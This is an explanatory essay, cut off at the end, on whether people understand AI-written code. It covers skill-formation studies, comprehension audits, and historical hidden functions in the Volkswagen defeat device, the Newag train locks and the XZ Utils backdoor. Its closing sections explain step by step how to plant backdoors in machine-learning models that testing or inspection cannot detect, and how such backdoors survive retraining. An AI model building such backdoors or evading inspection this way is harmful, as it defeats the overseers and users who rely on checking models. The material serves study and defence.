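Reviewing code takes skill as well as time. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when an AI system helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs as fast as they could, and then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

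The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), so a gap this large would be unlikely if the assistant made no difference. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

The gap was largest in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors) and smallest in reading code. A probable reason is that people learn debugging from their own mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Debugging is also the skill a reviewer most needs when an agent's code doesn't work as intended. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

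The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant. The four people who let the assistant write all the code finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%. Two who let it write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that these groups are small and that nobody formally tested the differences between them. The participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more with any approach.

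Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants who asked for explanations gained most, and those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. A set of trials with 1,222 participants showed an overall loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. People seem to learn less when they ask an AI system to do the work than when they ask it to explain, although participants in both studies chose how to use it.

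Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about one unfamiliar library in about an hour, so their result is not evidence that experienced engineers are forgetting what they know. Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could only chat. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less of the user, but they did not test this.

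Developers often describe AI as a way to learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. In 36.9% of cases, the answers described work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some of these developers picked up new skills, but someone who can produce code only with an AI system's help may be poorly placed to notice during review when that code is wrong.

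### Programs that outlive their authors

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that even a careful reader of a program could miss the most important part of it. He argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main purpose of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand. By a theory he meant the understanding that lets them explain why each part is the way it is and work out how to change it when the world changes. In his terms, a program dies when the team that holds this theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur wrote that a new team has to rebuild the theory to revive the program.

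A bank's program might refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance, except from accounts whose numbers begin with 99. The original programmers would know why the exception exists, but a newcomer who can easily read the line may not be able to tell from the code. The exception might be for the bank's own settlement accounts, which are allowed to go below zero overnight. It might also be left over from a test, or be a backdoor.

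Many banks and government agencies have had this problem with their COBOL systems. COBOL dates from 1959, and its designers made it resemble English so that non-specialists could follow it. A line such as `SUBTRACT WITHDRAWAL FROM BALANCE` hardly needs explaining. Yet after decades of amendments, and with the original programmers long retired, an organisation may have nobody who knows why a program treats certain cases as it does. A common response is to leave the old program alone and build new software around it.

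This precedent is partly reassuring, since most of these old programs still work. But the programmers who wrote them once understood them, and years of daily use have exposed many of their faults. A program that agents wrote last week and nobody has read has neither advantage. It also changes faster, and Naur's account suggests that a lack of understanding does the most harm when a program is changed.

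AI systems could also help. A model can search a million lines of old code for every place that mentions accounts beginning with 99 and explain each one in plain language. That would make it much easier for a new team to rebuild the theory, if somebody wants to learn it and checks the explanations against the code.

### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with "comprehension audits", designed for the leading AI companies. An independent auditor picks a substantial piece of work, such as a new way of training a model, which may consist of hundreds of separate changes. The auditor studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use software to find and display their work,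 but they have to answer without AI help.

The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the decisions behind it, and how the code behaves, including how it fails. For experimental results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single member has to know everything. The answers should reflect what the team understood when it approved the work, so a team that learns the code the night before being questioned is not supposed to pass.

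In one of the proposal's fictional examples, agents have written most of a program that runs experiments, scores them and passes the best model on to other teams. All the tests pass, people have reviewed every change, and the team lead explains the design well. When someone asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, he says the program leaves it out. A colleague then finds the code, which fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An experiment that stopped early could therefore beat one that finished, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened.

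After a failure, the company must hold back every system that depends on the work, including those for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the code. Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

Auditors could examine only a small sample. If a fraction f of all work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random from all the work, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits have a just over 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching 99% takes 44 audits if f is 10%, and 90 if f is 5%. If the auditors instead picked a few teams and examined several pieces from each, they could more easily miss failures concentrated in other teams.

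This would be a good way to detect that a company is losing its understanding of its code, but a poor way to find one particular hidden function. If a backdoor sits in one of 1,000 pieces of work, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of even selecting that piece. The team might pass without noticing the backdoor. An employee who planted it would understand it and could do very well in the examination.

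Understanding may still help security indirectly, because people who know what a program should do are more likely to notice when it does something else. A study of three software projects, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, offers some evidence that review itself is valuable. In that study, participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release.

### Objections to comprehension audits

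Employees who fear for their jobs might cram for an audit, or have an AI system feed them answers. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice and follow-up questions make this difficult, and that the company should not punish individuals for what an audit reveals. Their reply about cramming is more convincing for a large body of code than for a small change, which a capable engineer could master in an evening. An auditor may also hesitate to stop a release if the company pays them or if their access depends on its goodwill. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor, although few organisations yet have the expertise to carry them out.

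Another objection is that the audits would slow down any company that adopted them. The proposed trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time but only 150 hours of the company's, not counting preparation for access. A leading AI company could easily spare that time. The main delay would come from engineers spending time understanding code that they could otherwise have merged, and this delay grows as agents become more productive. A company that fears its rivals will be tempted to lower the standard, so the authors want rules that bind all of them.

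The most basic disagreement is about whether people need to understand the code if AI systems can review it. Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has proved that AI review is adequate. But nobody has shown that human understanding is adequate either. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and the company estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. A better argument for human understanding is that it fails in different ways from AI review, so each can catch some of what the other misses. That depends on people forming their own view of the code, which they will not do if they read only a model's summary.

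No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make such an audit possible, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

### What the law asks of overseers

Some industries already certify people as well as equipment. Operators of nuclear power plants, for example, must hold licences, as Bodkin and colleagues mention. The closest rule for AI is article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not specify well how much overseers must understand. It also asks that overseers be able to interpret and override the system's output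 and stop the system, and that they stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

An overseer could meet all these requirements without reading any code. Someone who supervises a system for sorting job applications might know its error rates, recognise the cases it handles badly and have the authority to reject its advice without knowing whether it contains a hidden function. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, but not the ordinary software that AI systems write. If agents write a company's payroll program, the article does not require anyone there to understand it.

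## How programs have hidden functions from the people who run them

The bank program's exception for account numbers beginning with 99 may be harmless, but suppose a programmer added it to steal money. The trigger is a withdrawal from such an account, and the effect is that the program skips the balance check. Concealment is whatever keeps other people from noticing. Here the exception looks like a rule for the bank's own accounts, and a tester who doesn't know the number is unlikely to try it. Things outside the code can also conceal the function, such as a gap in the manual or a licence that forbids customers to take the program apart.

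Hidden functions differ in what starts them and in what their authors wanted. A backdoor is usually triggered by a signal from outside, such as a secret password. A logic bomb does its damage without an outside signal, when some condition comes true, such as a date arriving or the programmer's name disappearing from the payroll. An undocumented feature is one that the manual leaves out, often for mundane reasons. It may be a test menu that an engineer forgot to remove. Anyone who learns of that menu may be able to use it as a backdoor, even if the engineer never intended that.

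A flaw is hardest to prove deliberate when its author made it look like an honest mistake. If a reviewer finds it, the author can apologise and fix it. Such a flaw also needs no separate trigger code, because the author knows which input makes the program go wrong.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the driven wheels turn on rollers while the car follows a published schedule of speeds. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that could detect this test and turn down the emission controls at other times. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

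An emissions "defeat device" has one part that monitors whether a test could be under way and another that changes the car's behaviour if not. The monitoring can be crude as long as it doesn't mistake a test for an ordinary drive, because the car may then fail. Mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only makes the car run cleaner than its maker would like. In Cadillacs built from 1991 to 1995, General Motors used the air conditioning as the signal. Tests took place with it off, so the engine burned a richer and dirtier mixture whenever it was on. The company paid a fine of $11 million and had to recall the cars.

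Volkswagen's version was far more elaborate:

1. The engine computer started in test mode if the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the air pressure were within set limits, as they are on most drives.
2. It then kept track of the time t and the distance d. For each test profile it stored a lowest and a highest plausible distance, and it ruled that profile out for the rest of the drive as soon as d fell below d_lower(t) or rose above d_upper(t).
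3. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to other settings for the engine, including in many cars the recirculation of exhaust gas, which reduces nitrogen oxides.

The American city test, for example, covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds, an average of 34 km/h. A car that has gone 20 km in its first ten minutes cannot be taking that test. Software for the Passat dated December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel. For some profiles, holding the wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second ruled out a test, since nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by that date.

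Few people outside the industry could have read any of this. Bosch made the engine computer and wrote its software, which carmakers adjusted by setting parameters. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the function and that Volkswagen switched it on. Bosch documented the function for the carmaker. In one such document, the diagram of the test detection is on page 3,102 of 8,771, and test mode is called the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests that it concerns engine noise.

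Suspicion arose in 2014, when engineers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesels, measured on the road in normal driving, emitted many times more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models and before any outsider had published an analysis of the code.

That analysis followed within months. Felix Domke, a software engineer, investigated because his own Volkswagen was among the accused cars, as he explains in *Software-defined emissions*. He and Daniel Lange bought engine computers on eBay, then extracted and decompiled the software, according to Boing Boing's *Dieselgate* (2015). Domke later joined Contag and colleagues, who automated the search. Their tool searches for pairs of stored curves that a program looks up using the same time value and compares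 with the same distance. It then checks whether those curves fit a published test. The tool took less than two minutes per binary on average and found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 binaries it could analyse. In 333 of those 406, at least one test profile was active.

A tool like this finds only what resembles the known case. The same researchers found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X by hand. It used a timer set to 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) instead of distance curves, so their tool could not have detected it.

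Researchers found the distance check in Volkswagen software from as early as May 2007, more than eight years before the EPA's accusation. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

Other carmakers have fared better. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the main allegations. She held that a defeat device must be intended to make the emission controls work differently when it senses the test. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that she found no such devices in the Ford, Renault and Nissan cars but found some in cars from Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën,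 and that appeals were expected. If her reading stands, claimants in England will have to prove the software's purpose, which is much harder to establish from a binary than its behaviour.

### Trains that would not start after servicing

Volkswagen's customers had no sign that anything was wrong with their cars. Operators of the Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag could see that something was wrong, but the cause was hidden from them.

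In spring 2022 an independent workshop called SPS serviced the first of eleven Impuls trains belonging to the Lower Silesian Railways. Newag, the manufacturer, had bid about $750,000 more for the job. SPS followed Newag's manual of some 20,000 pages and reassembled the train. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but no power reached the motors, and the next train failed in the same way. Newag attributed this to a "safety system" that the manual did not mention, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023). Two trains that had never been to SPS's workshop also locked up with the same symptoms, which made faulty servicing a less plausible explanation.

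SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group known for its success in hacking competitions. They had no source code, and their software kit could load programs onto the train's computer but not copy them off it. Eventually they found a debugging interface and copied the memory byte by byte. Good disassemblers for the processor were scarce, so they improved an existing one. They looked for values that differed between copies from trains that ran and copies from trains that did not, and tested changes on a spare computer. The first train started 48 minutes before a delegation arrived from the railway, which had been planning to end SPS's contract.

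It took months more to work out why the trains had stopped. Some locked if they went ten days without running at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes, which also affected trains standing idle for other reasons. PC Gamer reports that the period later rose to 21 days and that the software also began to check the train's location. The code contained the coordinates of several workshops that could service trains, including Newag's own, which had an extra condition that the researchers took to be for testing. Other trains locked when somebody replaced a certain component, or after a million kilometres.

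One train that was not in a workshop at all reported a broken compressor on 21 November 2022, although mechanics found nothing wrong with it. The software produced this report whenever three conditions held:

```
day >= 21  and  month >= 11  and  year >= 2021
```

The programmer probably meant this logic bomb to trigger from 21 November 2021 onwards. But the program compares the day, month and year separately, so the condition is true only from the 21st to the end of the month in November and December. The train was due for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and returned in January 2022, when the condition was false. It then ran normally until the following November.

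An undocumented feature also cleared one of the locks when someone pressed the right buttons in the cab. A software update removed the feature after the press reported the first successful repair. Dragon Sector examined the software of 29 trains in all and found that 24 had functions missing from the official instructions.

The railway knew at once that something was wrong, but the public learned of the locks only in December 2023. The locks may have been in the trains long before they took effect, because a function that activates only after a million kilometres or at a major service can easily stay inactive for years.

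Newag denies that it programmed its trains to penalise customers for using other workshops. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector. The company is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Both suits were still open in March 2026. The Polish competition office has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* describes an audit, begun in March 2024, of another region's contract for 17 Newag trains.

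The copyright claim could affect operators outside Poland. Newag (2025) argues that only a lawful holder of a program may decompile it, and that the railway never bought a licence for the control software of its trains. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors that affect how it works. If the Polish courts accept that buying a train does not make the railway a lawful purchaser of the software in it, an operator that owns a train could have no right to decompile its software to find out why it won't start.

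### The XZ Utils backdoor

Anyone can read the source code of XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it when the backdoor was discovered, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). On several Linux systems, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine remotely, also loaded XZ's library.

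An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent over two years as a diligent contributor to the project, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Tan sent in small, useful patches from late 2021, while messages on the project's mailing list put pressure on its founder, Lasse Collin. Tan became co-maintainer and built a first release in March 2023. From then on, Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) notes that in July 2023 Tan switched off one feature of the library in a public service that automatically tests open-source programs, and that the backdoor later relied on this feature.

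The backdoor arrived in February 2024 in two parts. Most of it was disguised as test data. Compression tools are routinely tested on damaged files, so a file of apparent nonsense attracted no attention. The rest was a script that unpacked the hidden code. This script was not in the public repository, only in the release archives that Linux distributors build their own copies from. During the build, it added the hidden code to the library. On an affected machine, the SSH server then ran this code at every login that used a cryptographic key, and an attacker who sent the right hidden command could take control without logging in.

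Andres Freund, a database developer, found a backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that SSH logins on his test systems were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes how he recorded the server's execution with the hidden code active and inactive, then looked for the point where the recordings diverged. This was difficult because the code stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

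He could also compare the release archive with the repository, which is how he found that one line existed only in the archive. The project's history linked the disguised files to a particular account and included several attempts to remove the memory errors that had made him suspicious.

Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the backdoor's release. By then, only a few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions, mostly in pre-release form. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) credits early detection with preventing widespread exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advised users to go back to an earlier version. There was no obvious defendant, since Jia Tan was only the name on an account. Tan did not answer The Intercept's questions.

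### Readable code that misleads its readers

XZ was backdoored even though its source code was public. Tan could change the readable source without anyone's approval, but hid the malicious code in binary test files and a release archive, possibly because a stranger might have read the source. If so, XZ is weak evidence about how well reviewers would detect malicious code in readable source.

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write C programs that are as clear and innocent-looking as possible but secretly do something harmful, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from payments. They aim to get the source code past inspection by other programmers. An entry earns more points if the flaw, once found, could be mistaken for a beginner's error.

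One year entrants had to write a program that could send luggage to the wrong place, and a runner-up did it in 71 lines that the organisers called "extremely readable". In 2008 the task was to black out part of an image but still let someone recover what was underneath. The organisers received over 100 entries and admitted that the tricks were not easy to work out, even though they knew every program was supposed to contain one.

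The 2015 contest was about nuclear disarmament, where inspectors from rival countries may have to trust the same measuring software. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* names Linus Åkesson of Sweden as the winner. An encyclopedia article on the *Underhanded C Contest* explains that his program mixed up two formats for numbers with fractional parts, `float`, which usually takes up four bytes, and `double`, which usually takes up eight. If one part of a program stores measurements in one format and another part reads them in the other, the values are distorted, although each part looks correct by itself.

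The contest cannot show how often reviewers miss such tricks at work. Its winners are the best of many attempts, and C is unusually easy to abuse. A compiler for a stricter language would have rejected some of the entries. But reviewers at work have no reason to assume that a given program contains a trick, and they usually have to read far more than 71 lines.

### How the functions came to light

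All three discoveries began with a noticeable problem, not with someone reading source code. The problems were dirty exhaust on the road, trains that would not move and a half-second delay. Volkswagen's and Newag's source code was closed, so neither case shows whether open code would have deterred the people responsible. But both show that outsiders with enough skill and time can find and explain a hidden function without the source code.

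Once someone was suspicious, having readable material made the most difference. Other specialists could immediately check Freund's published report against the same public files, and one had already extracted the hidden code separately. Dragon Sector had to invent names for the variables and functions in the Newag software before they could explain it to anyone. Contag and colleagues relied partly on Bosch documents that car enthusiasts had traded online, and could not be completely sure the documents were genuine.

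These examples probably make outside observation look more reliable than it is, because people can only study hidden functions that somebody found. All three had side effects. If Tan's code had run faster, Freund might never have looked into it. A backdoor that causes no noticeable delay and has not yet been used may give no outward sign, and careful reading is then one of the few ways to find it.

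The security argument should therefore claim less about the value of reading code. The Underhanded C Contest shows that readable code is not enough to justify trust, and hidden functions can be found without it. With unreadable code, operators lose one chance of finding a hidden function and a much quicker way to confirm it. For every suspicious program, they would be in Dragon Sector's position and would need experts, physical access to the machine and a legal right to take the software apart.

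People looking for hidden code might also have nothing to compare a program with. Freund compared the same server with the hidden code active and inactive, and Dragon Sector compared trains that ran with trains that did not. Dragon Sector found this an ordeal because almost every train had a different version of the software. If programmers adjust their prompts and regenerate whole programs, as Stephen Cass expects, two versions could differ in thousands of harmless ways, which would make the one difference that matters much harder to find.

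## What testing and inspection can establish

An operator who cannot read a program can still run it and check the results. Whether this exposes a hidden function depends mainly on how rare the trigger is. In the bank program that makes an exception for account numbers beginning with 99, one random account number in a hundred triggers the exception. If a tester tries to withdraw too much from random accounts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of triggering it, and 460 have a 99% chance.

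A careful thief would choose a rarer trigger, such as having the program skip the balance check only when a payment's reference number equals one secret 64-bit value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 billion billion, so the chance that n random tests include the right one is about n/2⁶⁴. At a million tests a second, a trillion tests would take eleven and a half days and have about a 5 in 100 million chance of finding it. Trying every value at that rate would take more than 580,000 years.

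Random tests are better at measuring how a program behaves in ordinary use. If a program fails on one in a thousand of its normal inputs, 3,000 random tests drawn from those inputs have only about a 5% chance of all succeeding. So 3,000 successes in a row are good evidence that it fails less often than that. They provide hardly any evidence about an input that only a thief would send. Testers also have to vary the right conditions. The software in Newag's trains checked the date, location and distance travelled, none of which changes when somebody presses buttons in the cab.

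### Fuzzing

A tester who can observe which instructions a program executes can do far better than random guessing. Fuzzers generate test inputs automatically, and *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the popular ones work. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches something new, and makes small random changes to it. Older fuzzers got stuck when a program compared its input with a long constant, because a nearly correct guess had the same effect as a wrong one. Newer ones split the comparison into single bytes. A 64-bit constant then takes eight comparisons with 256 possibilities each, or at most 2,048 guesses instead of 2⁶⁴. This works on a binary, without anyone reading the code.

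The fuzzer also has to detect when it has triggered a backdoor. Most fuzzers look for crashes, and a well-written backdoor doesn't crash. Kokkonis and colleagues give the example of a version of sudo, a tool that lets a user run a command as somebody else, that always accepts the password "let_me_in". Every other wrong password produces an error message, but this one starts a new process. Their tool, ROSA, compares the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it receives similar inputs, and reports any differences. They tested it on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten made for the purpose. ROSA found all 17, in an hour and a half on average, and typically left a person with seven suspicious behaviours to check. An older tool found four. ROSA could miss a hidden function that only changed the amount of a payment, because that function might make the same requests as a legitimate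 one.

An attacker can defeat the guessing with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length and is practically impossible to reverse. The bank program would then store only the hash of the secret value and compare it with the hash of each reference number. Comparing the hashes byte by byte doesn't help a tester, because changing one byte of the input changes the whole hash unpredictably, and a match in the first byte gives no clue about the rest. The secret must be long and random. A tester with a list of common passwords would soon find "let_me_in", and someone with enough specialised hardware could try all 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit secret, so a sensible attacker would use 128 bits or more.

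A person who read the program could not work out the secret either, but would see that some reference number makes the program skip the balance check. That is reason enough to reject the program.

### No procedure is right about every program

No tool can report correctly, for every program, whether it contains a hidden function. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as sending credit card numbers to a thief. It states that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

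Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a proof for viruses that also works for other kinds of behaviour. Applied to the theft of card numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.
2. Suppose that a perfect detector of card-stealing programs exists.
3. Take any program P and disable its ability to send anything. Then write a new program that runs this harmless version of P and afterwards sends card numbers to a thief.
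4. The new program steals card numbers only if P stops. The detector's verdict on it would therefore reveal whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's result. So the detector cannot exist.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives a more direct argument, which imagines a program that contains a virus detector and runs it on itself. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases.

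Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. So when an operator regenerates software from a prompt, no tool can always determine whether the new version does the same things as a trusted old version.

### What the theorems leave open

These results apply equally to readable and unreadable programs, whoever wrote them, so they give no reason to keep code readable. As Evans points out, a detector must make some mistakes but could still be right about nearly all programs. Its makers can choose between more false alarms and more misses. Cohen likewise accepted that any particular virus can be detected. One of his viruses marks infected files with the number 1234567 on the first line, and a short program can refuse to run such files. The attacker can then change the number to 123456, and the defender has to update the program.

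The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so in theory one could simulate a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But a device with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, which is too many for this method to be practical.

A checker is more useful to an operator if it can classify a program as undecided, as well as safe or unsafe. The operator can then refuse to run anything undecided. That class would include Cohen's self-contradicting virus, but also some harmless programs. How many depends largely on how people or AI systems write them. A language like Zero makes every function declare its effects. Its compiler checks a program's text against fixed rules and rejects any program that breaks them, even a harmless one, so it does not have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. An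 operator could go further and demand a proof that the program meets its specification. Such demands used to be expensive because programmers had to do the extra work, but they may become more reasonable when an AI system does it.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Rice's theorem shows that any given detector will misclassify some program, but not that an attacker can write a useful program that evades it. Cryptography provides a way to write one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a supplier to train a model for deciding on loans. The supplier wants to sell applicants a secret service that makes tiny changes to an application so that the model approves it.

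A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. It is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and examining the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with a complete description of the model, including every weight. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, such as trying every possible key.

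The black-box construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The backdoor works like this:

1. The supplier creates a pair of keys and puts the public one into the model.
2. The model treats each application as three parts: most of the data (w), one bit for the desired answer (y), and a set of bits that hardly matter (σ), such as the last digits of various amounts.
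3. If σ is a valid signature on w and y, the model gives the answer y. Otherwise it gives the answer that the original model would have given.
4. For a paying customer, the supplier sets y to "approve", signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models disagree, so no feasible amount of testing can expose the backdoor if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them. The input has to be longer than the signature, which is usually hundreds of bits, so the method suits images and long documents better than short forms.

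Goldwasser and colleagues first explain the idea with a simple checksum. The model sorts the input values into, for example, 2,048 groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, as a secret pattern requires. A random input passes with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, but anyone who examines the model can copy the pattern and use the backdoor. If the backdoor uses digital signatures instead, an outsider who has the model and many doctored applications still cannot make a new one, so the supplier's customers cannot sell their own.

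Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the check, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that anyone inspecting the weights could readily discover it. An inspector who did so could refuse the model but could not trigger the check.

The bank might also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may have no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can put three copies of a network side by side and let them vote. Slightly changing any single weight then never changes the result, so the usual training method, which relies on the effects of such changes, leaves the network as it was. Adding random noise to each application is more promising, because one wrong bit invalidates a signature. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and a supplier who expects the noise can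 encode the signature so that it survives some errors.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

For one simple kind of network, Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability. The method for training it, random Fourier features, uses a single hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer has a list of random weights gᵢ, one for each input value. The unit multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the products, which gives ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ for an input x. It then adds a random number bᵢ and computes

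cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Training keeps gᵢ and bᵢ fixed and adjusts only each unit's weight in a final sum. The network answers yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative.

To plant the backdoor, the supplier tampers only with the random weights:

1. It picks a secret key k, a list of changes to a few of the input values.
2. It draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ lies very close to the midpoint between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5.
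3. It trains the network honestly on the bank's data.
4. To reverse the answer for an application x, it submits x + k. The angle inside every cosine then changes by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign, since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. Every unit changes sign, so the final sum does too.

The network contains no check that an inspector could point to. Weights chosen honestly form a smooth cloud of points, while the supplier's lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can easily see the layers by looking along its direction. Without k, detecting them is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The backdoor is therefore hard to detect only if no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can find approximately short vectors in every lattice or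 estimate how short the shortest one is. Some newer encryption rests on related assumptions, but nobody has proved them, and a sufficiently good algorithm would make the backdoor detectable.

The construction also has weaknesses that don't depend on this kind of mathematics. The supplier adds the same key k every time, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find k and reuse it. A bank could prevent the backdoor by choosing the random numbers itself, if it could verify that the supplier used them. The key may also give its holder little advantage, because an outsider without it can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

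Their own backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the network's output. It works in deeper networks, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random weights and the remaining layers never amplify or shrink differences too much. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one, because honest networks also have pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the owner can find these pairs efficiently.

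It is less clear how far white-box undetectability extends to the networks companies use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves it for trained image classifiers, but only when the backdoored model is compared with a copy of the original that has added noise. Eggen and colleagues criticise this standard of comparison as unnatural, but they only conjecture that their own backdoor in image classifiers is undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples gets no cryptographic protection.

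### The backdoor in ordinary Python

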